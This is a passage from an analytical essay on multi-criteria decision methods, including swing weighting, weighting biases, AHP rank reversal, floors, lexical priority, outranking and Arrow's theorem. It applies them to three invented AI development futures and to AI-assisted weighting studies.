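The claim that safety matters more than welfare is not enough to set their weights, because the weights also depend on the range each scale covers. If the safety scale ran from a 1.1% chance of catastrophe to a 1% chance, and the welfare scale ran from today's life expectancy to 20 more healthy years for everyone, many people who agree with the claim would still rather move welfare from 0 to 100 than safety. If the safety scale ran from a 50% chance of catastrophe to a 1% chance, most of them would choose safety.

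Swing weighting takes account of each dimension's range when setting the weights. The analyst asks people to imagine an option with the worst score on every dimension and say which dimension they would most like to raise to its best score. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and they rate the other swings against it. If safety gets 100, welfare 80, dispersion 40 and autonomy 30, dividing each by the sum of 250 gives weights of 0.40, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.12.

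The Jones family did this when choosing a toaster. Fred cared most about even toasting, but his daughter pointed out that every toaster on the shortlist toasted well. The family therefore gave evenness half the weight of price, which varied by £12. The manual adds that it can be right to give safety less weight than maintenance costs if all the options are about equally safe.

When a criterion's range changes, its weight should change too. If each extra unit is worth the same, halving the range halves the value of moving from its worst end to its best, and the analyst then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. People debating AI have very different ranges in mind. Someone comparing two regulations may be thinking of a small difference in risk, and someone comparing a global pause with no regulation may be thinking of a very large one. They can disagree about how much weight safety deserves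 and still value a given reduction in risk equally.

### How people set weights in experiments

People adjust their weights much less than they should when the range of the options changes. In an early experiment, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked college students how important various attributes were when judging apartments and natural gas plant sites. Changing the range had a negligible effect on the weights.

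von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested two weighting methods and found too little adjustment with both. They measured it with an index on which 0 means that people ignored the range and 1 means that they adjusted fully. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives their results as ranging from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

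The index depends heavily on how people are asked for their weights. Gregory Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments comparing three methods. The index was only 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weights, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when people had to state exact trade-offs. This supports swing weighting over direct ratings, but even the better methods fell well short of 1.

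Monat shows how this can change a decision. A buyer puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The analyst rescales every attribute so that the best car gets 10 and the worst gets 0, so a $200 difference covers the whole price scale. The cheapest car, a Cavalier, wins with 7 points, while the Accord, which is best on everything except price, gets 3. With weights fully adjusted to these ranges, the Accord wins easily. But if the buyer adjusts only as much as Fischer's participants did with swing weights, the Cavalier still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94.

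Monat concludes that analysts should fix the ends of each scale at the best and worst values the decision-maker can reasonably imagine, rather than stretching the scale to fit the options, and then use ordinary importance weights. This works better for cars than for AI, because an experienced buyer knows roughly what cars cost. People's ideas of the best and worst that AI could bring range from a modest rise in productivity to human extinction, so asking them to imagine the ends of the scale would shift their disagreement to where those ends should be.

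In five of six experiments by Beattie and Baron, which Monat reviews, weights did not respond to the range. The exception used invented scales that participants could not connect with anything they knew. People may therefore judge importance by a range they already know, so the experiments do not show that they are simply careless. This habit is sensible in daily life but misleading when the options being compared differ much less, or much more, than usual.

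Splitting one dimension into several can also distort the weights, because the parts together often receive more weight than the whole did. Researchers call this the splitting bias. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) reviewed five sets of experiments, all of which found that splitting changed the weights. In *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008), local residents and university students weighed the effects of regulating a lake and river system. The bias appeared even among participants whom the researchers had told to avoid it.

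The three futures illustrate this effect. With four equal weights, Paced beats Fast by 65 to 60. Suppose an analyst splits welfare into health and prosperity and gives each future its old welfare score on both. If a panel again weights all the dimensions equally, welfare has a total weight of 0.4 and the other three dimensions have 0.2 each. Fast now wins by 66 to 62, although nobody has learned anything about AI or changed their values. Splitting safety into accidents and misuse in the same way would instead increase Paced's lead from 5 points to 10.

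In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs suggest that the bias arises because people start with equal weights and then adjust them too little towards what they really think. They used weights from employees of an electric utility to estimate and correct the effect. However, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) reports an experiment in which splitting a dimension sometimes lowered its weight. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn against inferring individual bias from group averages. If half a group puts nearly all the weight on safety and the other half puts it on welfare, the average looks even, though no member favours equal weights.

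Marttunen and colleagues also looked for these patterns in 61 real environmental and energy decisions. They found no general tendency towards equal weights. But the structure of the list seemed to affect the results when people first weighted broad headings and then divided each weight among the items below, particularly if some headings had more items than others. An analyst can check whether the winner changes across several versions of the list, but reports often omit this sensitivity test.

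### Rank reversal in the Analytic Hierarchy Process

Many people find it hard to assign numerical weights. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which Thomas Saaty developed, they instead compare two dimensions at a time, which takes six comparisons for four dimensions. They answer in words, and the method converts each answer to a number from 1 for "equally important" to 9 for "overwhelmingly more important".

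In one example from *Multi-criteria analysis*, a person rates the first criterion 5 against the second and 9 against the third, and rates the second 3 against the third. A simple way to find the weights is to take the geometric mean of each criterion's ratings, including a 1 for the comparison with itself, and then scale the results to sum to 1. This gives weights of about 0.75, 0.18 and 0.07. The ratings are not quite consistent, because the 5 and the 3 together imply that the first criterion should score 15 against the third, but the scale stops at 9. People using this method also usually rate importance before anyone has stated the ranges, which makes it easy to make the mistake that swing weighting is meant to prevent.

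The best-known defect of the analytic hierarchy process is that adding an option can reverse the order of options already on the list, as Belton and Gear showed in 1983. This happens because the original method converts the options' scores on each dimension into shares of a total, so a new option changes everyone's share.

For example, we can compare only Fast and Paced from the three futures, with a weight of 0.4 on welfare and 0.2 on each of the other dimensions, and assume that people's comparisons match the ratios of the scores. Fast's share of welfare is then 90 out of 140, its share of autonomy is 50 out of 120, and so on. Fast wins by 0.506 to 0.494. If we add an exact copy of Fast, perhaps because two ministries have submitted the same plan under different names, Fast and its copy each get 0.332, and Paced wins with 0.336.

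Adding the copy of Fast cuts Fast's 40-point lead on welfare from 29% of all the welfare points to 17%. It cuts Paced's 30-point lead on safety less, from 27% of the safety points to 20%, because the copy adds few safety points. The ranking reverses because the weights stay the same after the scales have shrunk by different amounts. The plain weighted sum avoids this if the ends of the scales stay fixed, and gives Fast 66 and Paced 62 however many copies anyone adds.

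Rank reversal occurs in other methods too. Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025), in *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, built software to look for it and checked 27 combinations of method and data reproduced from published examples. They first made losing options slightly worse, and the winner stayed the same in 26 of the 27 cases. They then compared the options two at a time and found circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, in 4 cases. Finally, they combined the pairwise results into a new ranking, which differed from the original in 13 cases.

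Some scholars hold that a reliable method should never behave this way. Others reply that decision analysis helps people form a view rather than uncovering an existing ranking, so some instability is to be expected. The second position is reasonable when two options are nearly tied, as Fast and Paced are here. But it is not very reassuring in a political dispute, where someone who wanted Paced to win could make it win by proposing another version of Fast.

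### Weighted scoring in decisions about AI

Recent studies apply these methods to particular AI systems, or use AI to carry out the analysis. *AI in Public Decision-Making* (de Fine Licht and Folland, 2025) gives public officials a five-step procedure for deciding whether to use an AI system. Officials first identify harms and benefits to people's well-being, and second, weigh them. Third, they check the system's technical and legal quality, and a serious failure there can rule it out whatever its benefits. Fourth, they eliminate options that are clearly worse than others. Fifth, they submit any remaining conflict to public deliberation.

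The weighing step multiplies three scores from 1 to 5: how severe an effect is, how avoidable it is, and whether it would have happened without the system. It then divides the result for benefits by 1.5, because many philosophers think the reason not to cause a harm is stronger than the reason to provide an equal benefit. Multiplying makes sense because even a severe harm counts little against a system if the harm would have happened anyway.

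De Fine Licht and Folland's scoring instructions contradict their formula. A harm that officials could have avoided completely scores 5, but the formula subtracts that score from 6 before multiplying, and does the same with the score for whether the harm would have happened anyway. Their worked example draws on the Dutch government's use of software to detect welfare fraud and on the scandal in which it wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. They suggest hypothetical scores of 5, 4 and 5 and conclude that the ethical concern is high, but the formula gives 5 × 2 × 1 = 10, only 10 out of a possible 125. Multiplying the three scores directly gives 100, which is presumably what they intended.

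Officials could correct this easily, but it shows how a formula can make a judgement look precise even though people reached it without the formula. The scores were also chosen with hindsight, after a court had ruled against the fraud-detection system and the scandal had become public. De Fine Licht and Folland say the case illustrates the framework but does not validate it, and they propose trials in public agencies to test whether the framework improves decisions.

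*HugSelect* (2026) describes software that helps developers choose an AI model. In its example, a suitable task and a permissive licence each get a weight of 0.25, the file format gets 0.20, and efficiency and reliability get 0.15 each. For continuous measures such as a model's size or number of downloads, the software sets the ends of the scale at the lowest and highest values, much as Monat's analyst did with car prices. A small difference between similar models could therefore have a large effect on the total unless the weights change with the range.

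Other researchers have AI systems supply the weights. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) has one AI play every member of a panel. Each simulated expert proposes a set of weights, and the procedure ranks possible paths for society by the average of the experts' totals. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) uses several AI agents to weight criteria for running healthcare services. It collects their weights before and after different kinds of deliberation, then looks for a decision that holds up across the whole range of weights, including combinations that no agent proposed.

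Using a range is more cautious than averaging, but either way the spread of the weights measures how much AI models' outputs vary. Patients and hospital staff might disagree far more widely, or about different things. Agreement among experts invented by a single model is weaker evidence still, because they all share that model's training and errors. Such panels can help an analyst find overlooked dimensions or test whether a conclusion depends on one contested weight, but researchers can learn how much welfare a population would give up for more autonomy only by asking people, with the ranges stated.

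## Limits, strict priorities and vetoes: rules that refuse some trade-offs

In a weighted sum, a high score on one dimension can compensate for a low score on another, so a future can win however dangerous it is. With a weight of 0.7 on welfare and 0.1 on each of the other dimensions, Fast would still win if its safety score fell from 40 to zero, with 74 points against 63 for Centralised. Many people would say that no amount of prosperity could justify such a future. To reflect that view, the judgement needs a non-compensatory rule, such as a minimum limit, a strict order of priority among the dimensions, or a veto.

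### Minimum limits

A minimum limit, or floor, is a score that an option must reach on some dimension to stay in consideration. A floor of 50 on safety removes Fast, which scores 40. A floor of 30 on dispersion of power removes Centralised, which scores 10. This leaves only Paced, without anyone having to say how much welfare a point of safety is worth. Human rights often act as floors, and some AI companies' capability thresholds resemble floors.

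*Multi-criteria analysis* calls this a conjunctive rule, because an option has to pass every test. A disjunctive rule requires it to pass only one. If a future must score at least 90 on at least one criterion, Fast passes on welfare, Centralised passes on safety, and only Paced fails. Such a rule might suit an employer looking for candidates with one outstanding talent, but applied to humanity's future it would let one outstanding score excuse low scores on everything else.

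Floors also allow a shortcut that the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. If the safety floor were 40, both Fast and Paced would pass, and a satisficing government would choose whichever it considered first.

A floor can let a small change in one score reverse the verdict. Suppose an analyst applies both floors and then ranks the remaining futures by the welfare-heavy weights above. If Fast scored 49 for safety, it would be excluded and Paced would win, but at 50 Fast would pass and beat Paced by 79 to 56. That one-point difference may be well within the error of the estimate. Such a sharp change in the verdict is reasonable when something important changes at the floor. For example, someone might set the dispersion floor at the point below which voters and courts could no longer remove the people in power.

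Once an option meets the safety floor, extra safety may count for little or nothing. Gallazzi, Muratori and colleagues (2025) describe this problem with pollution limits in *Multi-Criteria Decision Aiding techniques in the sustainability arena*. Cleaner air usually costs money, so planners who look for the cheapest project within the limit almost always choose one that pollutes nearly as much as the limit allows.

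The result depends heavily on who sets the floors and when. A single floor can eliminate all but one of the three futures: 75 on welfare leaves only Fast, 75 on safety leaves only Centralised, and 60 on autonomy leaves only Paced. *Multi-criteria analysis* accepts floors set independently and for recognised reasons, such as an existing safety standard. It warns that floors chosen after seeing the scores can introduce an unexamined judgement about importance. Even an independent floor may rest on an earlier trade-off. According to Gallazzi and colleagues, the committees that set pollution limits consider both the medical evidence and the cost of compliance to the economy.

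If the safety floor rises to 75 and the dispersion floor stays at 30, all three futures fail. That may be the right verdict, and it is a good reason to look for a fourth. But a government with only these three options must relax one of the floors. Paced misses the safety floor by 5 points and Centralised misses the dispersion floor by 20, so Paced seems closer to passing. Comparing the shortfalls, however, assumes an exchange rate between safety and dispersion, which the floors were supposed to make unnecessary. The government could avoid this by deciding beforehand which dimension comes first.

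### Strict priority

Under strict priority, also called lexical priority, the most important dimension decides, and the next one counts only if the options tie. Dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. If safety comes first, Centralised wins, and it would still win if its other three scores fell to zero. Fast wins if welfare comes first, and Paced wins if either autonomy or dispersion does.

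The best-known use of strict priority is in the political philosophy of John Rawls, who ranked a principle of equal basic liberties above his principles about opportunity and economic inequality. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1981) wrote that these liberties have "an absolute weight" against reasons of public good. In his view, a government may not deny a group the vote on the grounds that its members would block policies that promote economic growth, even if the people who lose the vote would themselves become richer. It may restrict a basic liberty only to protect other basic liberties.

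Rawls gave this priority only to a short list of liberties, including freedom of thought, the political liberties, freedom of association and the rule of law, and not to liberty in general. He feared that a longer list would bring back the unguided balancing he wanted to avoid. The priority also leaves room for regulation, such as rules of order in a debate, and it applies only where social conditions allow people to exercise the liberties effectively. Paced's 70 to 50 lead over Fast in autonomy would therefore not decide the matter for Rawls, who would ask whether either future denied anyone a liberty on the list.

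Extinction would end every liberty, so a follower of Rawls could accept some restrictions on liberty to prevent it. They would then have to say how large the risk of extinction must be to justify those restrictions.

### The objection from small probabilities

Suppose that reducing catastrophic risk takes strict priority over everything else. A government that could either eradicate malaria or lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion would then have to leave malaria alone. Welfare, autonomy and the dispersion of power could matter only when two policies carried exactly the same risk, which practically never happens.

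Huemer (2010) shows in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that the problem affects any strict priority. His example is the principle that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. If any chance of innocence rules out punishment, courts can never convict anyone. If the principle applies only when a defendant is certainly innocent, it will hardly ever apply. The remaining option is a probability threshold between these extremes.

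The small-probability objection applies even if a catastrophe is not treated as infinitely bad. Infinite values cause a separate problem, which Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, illustrates with a doctor choosing between three medicines. Each would cure a fatal disease, but they carry a 20%, a 1% and a minute chance of killing the patient. If death is an infinite loss, any chance of it is an infinite expected loss, so all three medicines come out equally bad. Smith avoids this by recording deaths and lesser harms on separate scales and comparing deaths first. The medicine with the minute risk then correctly ranks above the one with the 1% risk. But this method still forbids a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend, because the drive carries a tiny risk of a fatal accident.

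### Repairs and what they cost

A simple repair is to ignore small differences in risk. For example, safety could have priority only when the risks of two policies differ by more than half a percentage point. In all other cases, the choice would depend on welfare.

| Policy | Risk of catastrophe | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 50 |
| B | 1.4% | 60 |
| C | 1.8% | 70 |

The rule ranks B above A and C above B on welfare, because the difference in risk within each pair is too small to count. But the difference between A and C is large enough to count, so the rule ranks A above C on safety. Whichever policy the government adopts, the rule favours replacing it with another.

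A rule could instead give safety priority only above a certain probability. For example, a government might forbid any AI release with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and weigh smaller risks against benefits. Suppose two highly beneficial releases each carry an independent risk of 0.9%. The rule lets the government approve either one, whether or not it approves the other. Together they carry a risk of about 1.8%, so the rule forbids the pair. Huemer regards this as a paradox, because two acts that are each appropriate regardless of the other should be appropriate together.

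The threshold is also hard to justify. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that if some benefit outweighs a small risk, a larger benefit should seemingly outweigh a larger risk. A government that accepts a 0.9% risk for a cure for cancer would have to explain why a cure for every disease could not justify a 1.1% risk.

Applying the limit to the total risk would remove the paradox. Huemer objects that a society that holds millions of trials is almost certain to convict some innocent people, so a limit on the total would prohibit any workable criminal justice system. This objection is weaker for extinction, because it can happen only once and people should worry about its cumulative probability. But the government would still have to choose a period over which to add up the risk. An activity with a 0.01% risk each year would reach a 1% limit in about a century. If the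 count then restarted, the rule would no longer limit the total risk.

Huemer also considers a limit on the risk to each individual. This works better for trials, because each citizen's chance of a wrongful conviction is small. However, a limit of 10% would allow a soldier to destroy one of ten cities picked at random, but not to shoot a man with a 10.1% chance of being a civilian. For extinction, the change makes no difference, because everyone would die in the same event. The two AI releases would still expose each person to a risk of about 1.8%.

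In *Moral priorities under risk* (2018), Chad Lee-Stronach proposed a different repair, which is to ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes. Smith develops this idea and shows that the verdict can then depend on how someone describes the outcomes. Suppose that ten pills in a pile of 10 million are poisoned, the rest cure headaches, and we ignore any chance below 1 in 5 million. The chance of picking a poisoned pill is 1 in a million, so we count it. But if we list each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a chance of only 1 in 10 million, and we ignore them all. An analyst could exclude the risk from AI in the same way, by dividing it into enough separate routes to disaster.

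Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are abnormal, meaning that they would need a special explanation, rather than outcomes that are merely improbable. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and a sound car would need such an explanation, but picking a poisoned pill from a pile that contains some would not, however finely the outcomes are divided. This solves the pill problem, but people who disagree about AI would probably disagree about normality too. Someone who expects advanced AI to escape human control by default would not consider a catastrophe abnormal, while a sceptic would think it needed a special explanation.

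Huemer would give up strict priority. If violating a principle for certain has a large but finite weight *W*, a probability *p* of violating it has the weight *p* × *W*, so tiny risks count for much less than large ones. Enough welfare could then, in theory, justify any risk, which strict priority was meant to prevent. Huemer thinks this is acceptable because *W* can be so large that only extreme circumstances would outweigh it.

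### Outranking and the veto

Outranking methods compare options two at a time. One option outranks another if there are enough reasons to consider it at least as good and no overwhelming reason to deny it. Bernard Roy and his colleagues developed these methods in France in the 1960s, beginning with ELECTRE, whose name abbreviates the French for "elimination and choice expressing reality".

ELECTRE measures the case for one option outranking another by *concordance*, the total weight of the dimensions on which the first option scores at least as high as the second. Weights work like votes, so a lead of one point on a dimension counts as much as a lead of forty. *Discordance* measures the case against by how far the first option falls short on the dimensions it loses. A *veto threshold* is a shortfall on one dimension so large that it blocks outranking, however well the first option scores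 on the others. *Electre-Score* (2019) allows this threshold to vary with the level of performance.

The required concordance usually lies between 0.5 and one minus the smallest weight, according to *Optimization by Hybridization of a Genetic Algorithm with the PROMOTHEE Method* (2020). With four equal weights, that range is 0.5 to 0.75. The table uses 0.7, so an option has to match or beat its rival on at least three of the four dimensions. It sets the veto at a shortfall of 50 or more.

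| Does the first outrank the second? | Concordance | Largest shortfall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paced over Fast | 0.75 | 40, on welfare | Yes |
| Fast over Paced | 0.25 | 30, on safety | No |
| Fast over Centralised | 0.75 | 50, on safety | No, because of the veto |
| Centralised over Fast | 0.25 | 50, on dispersion | No |
| Paced over Centralised | 0.50 | 20, on welfare and safety | No |
| Centralised over Paced | 0.50 | 60, on dispersion | No |

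Paced outranks Fast, and Centralised remains unranked against both. Fast has enough support to outrank Centralised but is too far behind on safety.

Unlike a floor, a veto depends on the rival's score. If Centralised scored only 85 for safety, Fast's shortfall would be 45, too small for a veto, and Fast would outrank it even though Fast's own safety score would still be 40. Someone who thinks a safety score of 40 is intolerable whatever the alternatives score should use a floor.

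The original version, ELECTRE I, produces a shortlist instead of a full ranking. *Multi-criteria analysis* describes the shortlist in two ways that give different results here. It first defines the shortlist as the smallest group whose members, between them, outrank every option outside it. That group is Paced and Centralised. The manual later describes the promising options as those that outrank at least one other option and are not outranked themselves. Only Paced qualifies, so Centralised drops out merely because it is hard to compare.

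PROMETHEE, a related method from the 1980s, takes the size of each difference into account. Suppose a lead of 50 points or more on a dimension counts as a full preference and a smaller lead counts in proportion. For each pair of futures, the method takes a weighted average of these preferences across the dimensions. A future's score is how strongly it is preferred to the others, on average, minus how strongly the others are preferred to it. With equal weights, Paced scores 0.15, Fast 0.025 and Centralised −0.175. The method has no veto, so Fast ranks above Centralised despite its 50-point shortfall on safety. Another version of PROMETHEE can leave options unranked, but it gives the same order here.

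### Objections to outranking

The thresholds strongly affect the results. If the veto applied at a shortfall of 40, Paced would no longer outrank Fast, and none of the three futures would outrank another. If it applied only at 51, Paced would still outrank Fast and Fast would now outrank Centralised, but Paced would still not outrank Centralised, because Paced and Centralised each win two dimensions.

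*Multi-criteria analysis* gives an example with ten options. It first sets the thresholds at average values, then tightens them in 10% steps to shorten the list. It calls this pattern of steps "essentially arbitrary", but adds that other reasonable patterns usually change the results little. Two options remain at the end, and the manual says that choosing between them requires other techniques.

A later version, ELECTRE III, makes the veto gradual. *A theoretical look at ELECTRE TRI-nB and related sorting models* (2020) explains that an objection has an effect only when discordance exceeds the overall concordance. Suppose that discordance rises steadily from 0 at a shortfall of 20 to 1 at a shortfall of 50. Fast's concordance against Centralised is 0.75, so the credibility of the claim that Fast outranks Centralised stays at 0.75 until the shortfall on safety reaches 42.5. It falls to 0.5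 at a shortfall of 45, 0.1 at 49 and zero at 50. This avoids a sudden jump, but someone still has to choose where discordance begins and how much credibility is enough.

Outranking can also produce cycles, as majority voting can. With a required concordance of 0.7 and no ties, a cycle needs at least four options. Suppose that four plans rank, from best to worst, ABCD on welfare, BCDA on autonomy, CDAB on safety and DABC on dispersion, with gaps too small for a veto. Then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each on three of the four dimensions. Analysts often treat all the plans in a cycle as tied, which avoids an arbitrary winner but leaves the choice open.

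In ELECTRE I, as the manual presents it, whether one option outranks another can depend on a third, as with the Analytic Hierarchy Process. This is because the method divides each shortfall by the largest gap between any two options on that dimension. The table above avoids this dependence by setting the veto at a fixed number of points. Under ELECTRE I, Paced's 40-point shortfall on welfare is the largest welfare gap among the three futures, so its discordance against Fast is 1, the maximum. If the limit is 0.6, Paced does not outrank Fast. Adding a fourth future with a welfare score of 10 increases the largest gap to 80, which lowers Paced's discordance to 0.5, so Paced then outranks Fast.

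These problems may help explain why outranking is rare in official use. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) reports no known official composite index that uses ELECTRE or PROMETHEE. *Multi-criteria analysis* favours weighted scoring as more transparent, but acknowledges that outranking reflects a political reality, since an option that does very badly on one dimension may be unacceptable to the people it would harm.

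Defenders of outranking argue that its incomplete results are a strength. A weighted sum with equal weights puts Paced well ahead of Centralised but does not show that each wins on two dimensions. Under ELECTRE, neither has enough support to outrank the other. ELECTRE can also reproduce the small-improvement pattern, which a weighted sum cannot. If Centralised's welfare score rose from 70 to 71, the improved version would outrank the original but still be unranked against Paced.

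That does not prove that Paced and Centralised are incomparable in the philosophers' sense. Lowering the required concordance from 0.7 to 0.5 would make Paced outrank Centralised without any change to either future. Anyone who reports that the two are unranked should therefore give the thresholds and say whether the result holds when they change.

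## What social choice theorems prove about combining dimensions

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' views into one decision. Its theorems usually concern people, but the proofs also work if each voter is a dimension and each ballot is that dimension's ranking of the options. *Multidimensional Adjectives* (D'Ambrosio and Hedden, 2023) treats the meaning of some everyday adjectives as an aggregation problem, because whether such an adjective applies depends on several dimensions.

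### A majority cycle among the three futures

The simplest voting rule is to prefer whichever future is ahead on more dimensions. If we leave out dispersion of power for now, the invented futures rank as follows.

| Dimension | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Fast | Centralised | Paced |
| Autonomy | Paced | Fast | Centralised |
| Safety | Centralised | Paced | Fast |

Paced beats Fast on autonomy and safety, Fast beats Centralised on welfare and autonomy, and Centralised beats Paced on welfare and safety. Whichever future a committee chose, another would beat it on two of the three dimensions. If the committee compared two futures and then compared the winner with the third, the third would always win, so whoever set the agenda could decide the result.

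The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle among voters in 1785, but one person's preferences can form the same cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), experimenters found that people often have cyclical preferences when they compare options two at a time. Kenneth May suggested in 1954 that this happens because they prefer whichever option is better by more criteria.

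Adding dispersion of power removes the cycle. Paced now beats Fast by three dimensions to one, Fast beats Centralised by three to one, and Centralised and Paced tie. Paced is the only future that no other beats. The result is still not a proper ranking, because if Paced beats Fast and Fast beats Centralised, Paced should also beat Centralised.

Dispersion has this effect because it ranks the futures exactly as autonomy does, so that ranking is counted twice. Counting the welfare ranking twice would instead leave Fast unbeaten, and counting the safety ranking twice would leave Centralised unbeaten. An analyst could therefore leave any of the three futures unbeaten by splitting one dimension in two, without changing any weights. People who count dimensions this way need a reason for their list of dimensions that does not depend on the result.

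### Arrow's theorem

Other voting rules avoid cycles. With three options, the Borda count gives an option two points for each dimension on which it comes first, one for each on which it comes second and none for coming last. In the table above, every future gets three points. But if Centralised's welfare score fell from 70 to 40, Paced would have four points, Fast three and Centralised two. Paced would move ahead of Fast although neither one's scores had changed.

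In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could avoid all such defects. In its multi-criteria form, his theorem concerns a finite number of dimensions and at least three options. Each dimension ranks all the options, possibly with ties, and the rule has only these rankings to work with. Arrow's conditions are:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
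- *Ordering*: the result ranks all the options from best to worst, with ties allowed but no cycles and no unranked pairs.
- *Weak Pareto*: an option that is ahead of another on every dimension is ahead of it overall.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall order of two options depends only on how each dimension orders those two.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no dimension on which being ahead always puts an option ahead overall, whatever the other dimensions show.

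Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five. Majority voting fails the ordering condition, and the Borda count fails independence.

A group of dimensions is decisive if an option that is ahead on all of them is always ahead overall. Weak Pareto makes the group of all dimensions decisive. The proof shows that any decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating this step eventually leaves a single decisive dimension, called a dictator.

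The cycle shows how the narrowing works. Suppose that welfare and autonomy together are decisive. Fast is ahead of Centralised on both, so the rule ranks it higher overall. If the rule ranks Paced level with Fast or higher, it also ranks Paced above Centralised, although Paced is ahead of Centralised only on autonomy. If it ranks Paced below Fast, it does so although Fast is ahead of Paced only on welfare. Either way, one dimension has prevailed against all the others. By independence, it will prevail on that pair whenever the dimensions rank the two options as they do here.

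We still have to show that a dimension that prevails alone on one pair settles every pair. Suppose autonomy prevails alone in putting Paced above Centralised. The unrestricted domain also allows rankings in which autonomy orders the futures Paced, Centralised, Fast, and every other dimension puts Centralised first. In the combined ranking, Paced is then above Centralised because autonomy prevails on that pair, and Centralised is above Fast because all the dimensions agree, so Paced is above Fast. The other dimensions may order Paced and Fast either way, so by independence autonomy alone settles that pair. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs.

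### Which conditions make sense for dimensions

Economists have applied Arrow's framework to industrial choices with several criteria, as in a 1986 book by Arrow and Hervé Raynaud, but the fullest study of his conditions concerns scientific theories. Thomas Kuhn held that scientists judge theories by their accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that there is no unique algorithm for weighing these criteria. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, treats each criterion as a voter and points out that Arrow's theorem would then imply that there is no acceptable algorithm at all. This is worse than Kuhn's problem, which was that there are too many. The difference matters for AI because people who think that reasonable weightings differ have Kuhn's problem, and can still argue about which weighting to use.

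Weak Pareto is hard to reject. It is slightly weaker than the dominance principle, which Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, defend against recent counterexamples.

Non-dictatorship is more open to dispute when the voters are dimensions rather than people. Strict priority for safety makes safety a dictator in Arrow's sense but satisfies the other four conditions, so Arrow's theorem gives someone who accepts that priority no reason to abandon it. Okasha considers a similar view in science, that fit with the data always comes first, and objects that data contain noise, so the theory with the closest fit is not always the best one. Estimates of catastrophic risk are noisy too, and if the smallest difference in estimated risk decides the judgement, the judgement will often rest on an error.

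The philosopher Susan Hurley rejected unrestricted domain for moral values. She argued that a criterion such as safety, unlike a voter who can change their mind, can rank three fully described futures in only one way, so a rule for combining criteria need not handle rankings that never arise. This is a good reply for someone judging three known futures, but it helps less when a government has to adopt an assessment procedure before it knows how the options will score.

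In 1976, Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved versions of the theorem for a single fixed set of rankings. These versions replace independence with neutrality. Under neutrality, if the same dimensions favour A over B and C over D, the two pairs must get the same overall verdict. Someone judging AI has little reason to accept this, because A might be ahead of B by 40 points of welfare and C ahead of D by only one.

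Majority voting can sometimes work on a narrower domain. Suppose the options differed only in the speed of AI development, and each dimension had a best speed, with options getting steadily worse on either side of it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, majority voting then always produces a ranking, and the median voter's favourite wins. The three futures do not fit this pattern, because they also differ in who controls AI. Each of them comes last on some dimension, but if they differed only in speed, the middle option would never come last.

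Relaxing the ordering condition achieves little. Allan Gibbard proved that if "better" must be transitive but "equally good" need not be, every rule that meets Arrow's other conditions gives a veto to each member of some group of voters. If the voters are the dimensions and all of them have a veto, one future is better than another only when it is worse on none of them. The rule then ranks all three invented futures as equally good.

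Okasha shows that the remaining condition, independence, combines two requirements. The first is that the verdict on two options should depend only on how those two perform. This is attractive, and rank reversal in the Analytic Hierarchy Process is so troubling because it violates this requirement. The second is that only the order of the options' scores should count, not the size of the gaps between them. There is little reason to accept this for dimensions of AI development, provided that the size of the gaps is meaningful.

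### What richer information makes possible

The economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to numerical scores and asked how much information a rule needs. He described each kind of information by the changes to the scores that leave it intact. An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves the order. An interval scale allows only multiplying every score by the same positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale allows only the multiplication, as in converting metres to feet. An analyst may rescale two dimensions independently if they have no common unit, but must use the same multiplier for both if their units are comparable.

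A rule that respects the available information must give the same ranking after any harmless change. The table shows which rules can do this while satisfying Arrow's other conditions. The independence condition now allows a rule to use the scores of the two options being compared.

| What the scores convey | A rule that works |
|---|---|
| Order only | None |
| Order, with levels comparable across dimensions | Rank by each option's lowest score |
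| Interval scales with unrelated units | None |
| Interval scales with comparable units | Weighted sum |
| Ratio scales with unrelated units and no negative scores | Weighted product |

Interval scales alone do not avoid Arrow's result, because the size of a gap on an interval scale has meaning only relative to another gap. An analyst can stretch and shift the welfare scale so that Fast's lead over Paced changes from 90 against 50 to 51 against 50. A third option could show whether that lead was large or small, but the independence condition forbids using it. With only two options to compare, an interval scale conveys only their order.

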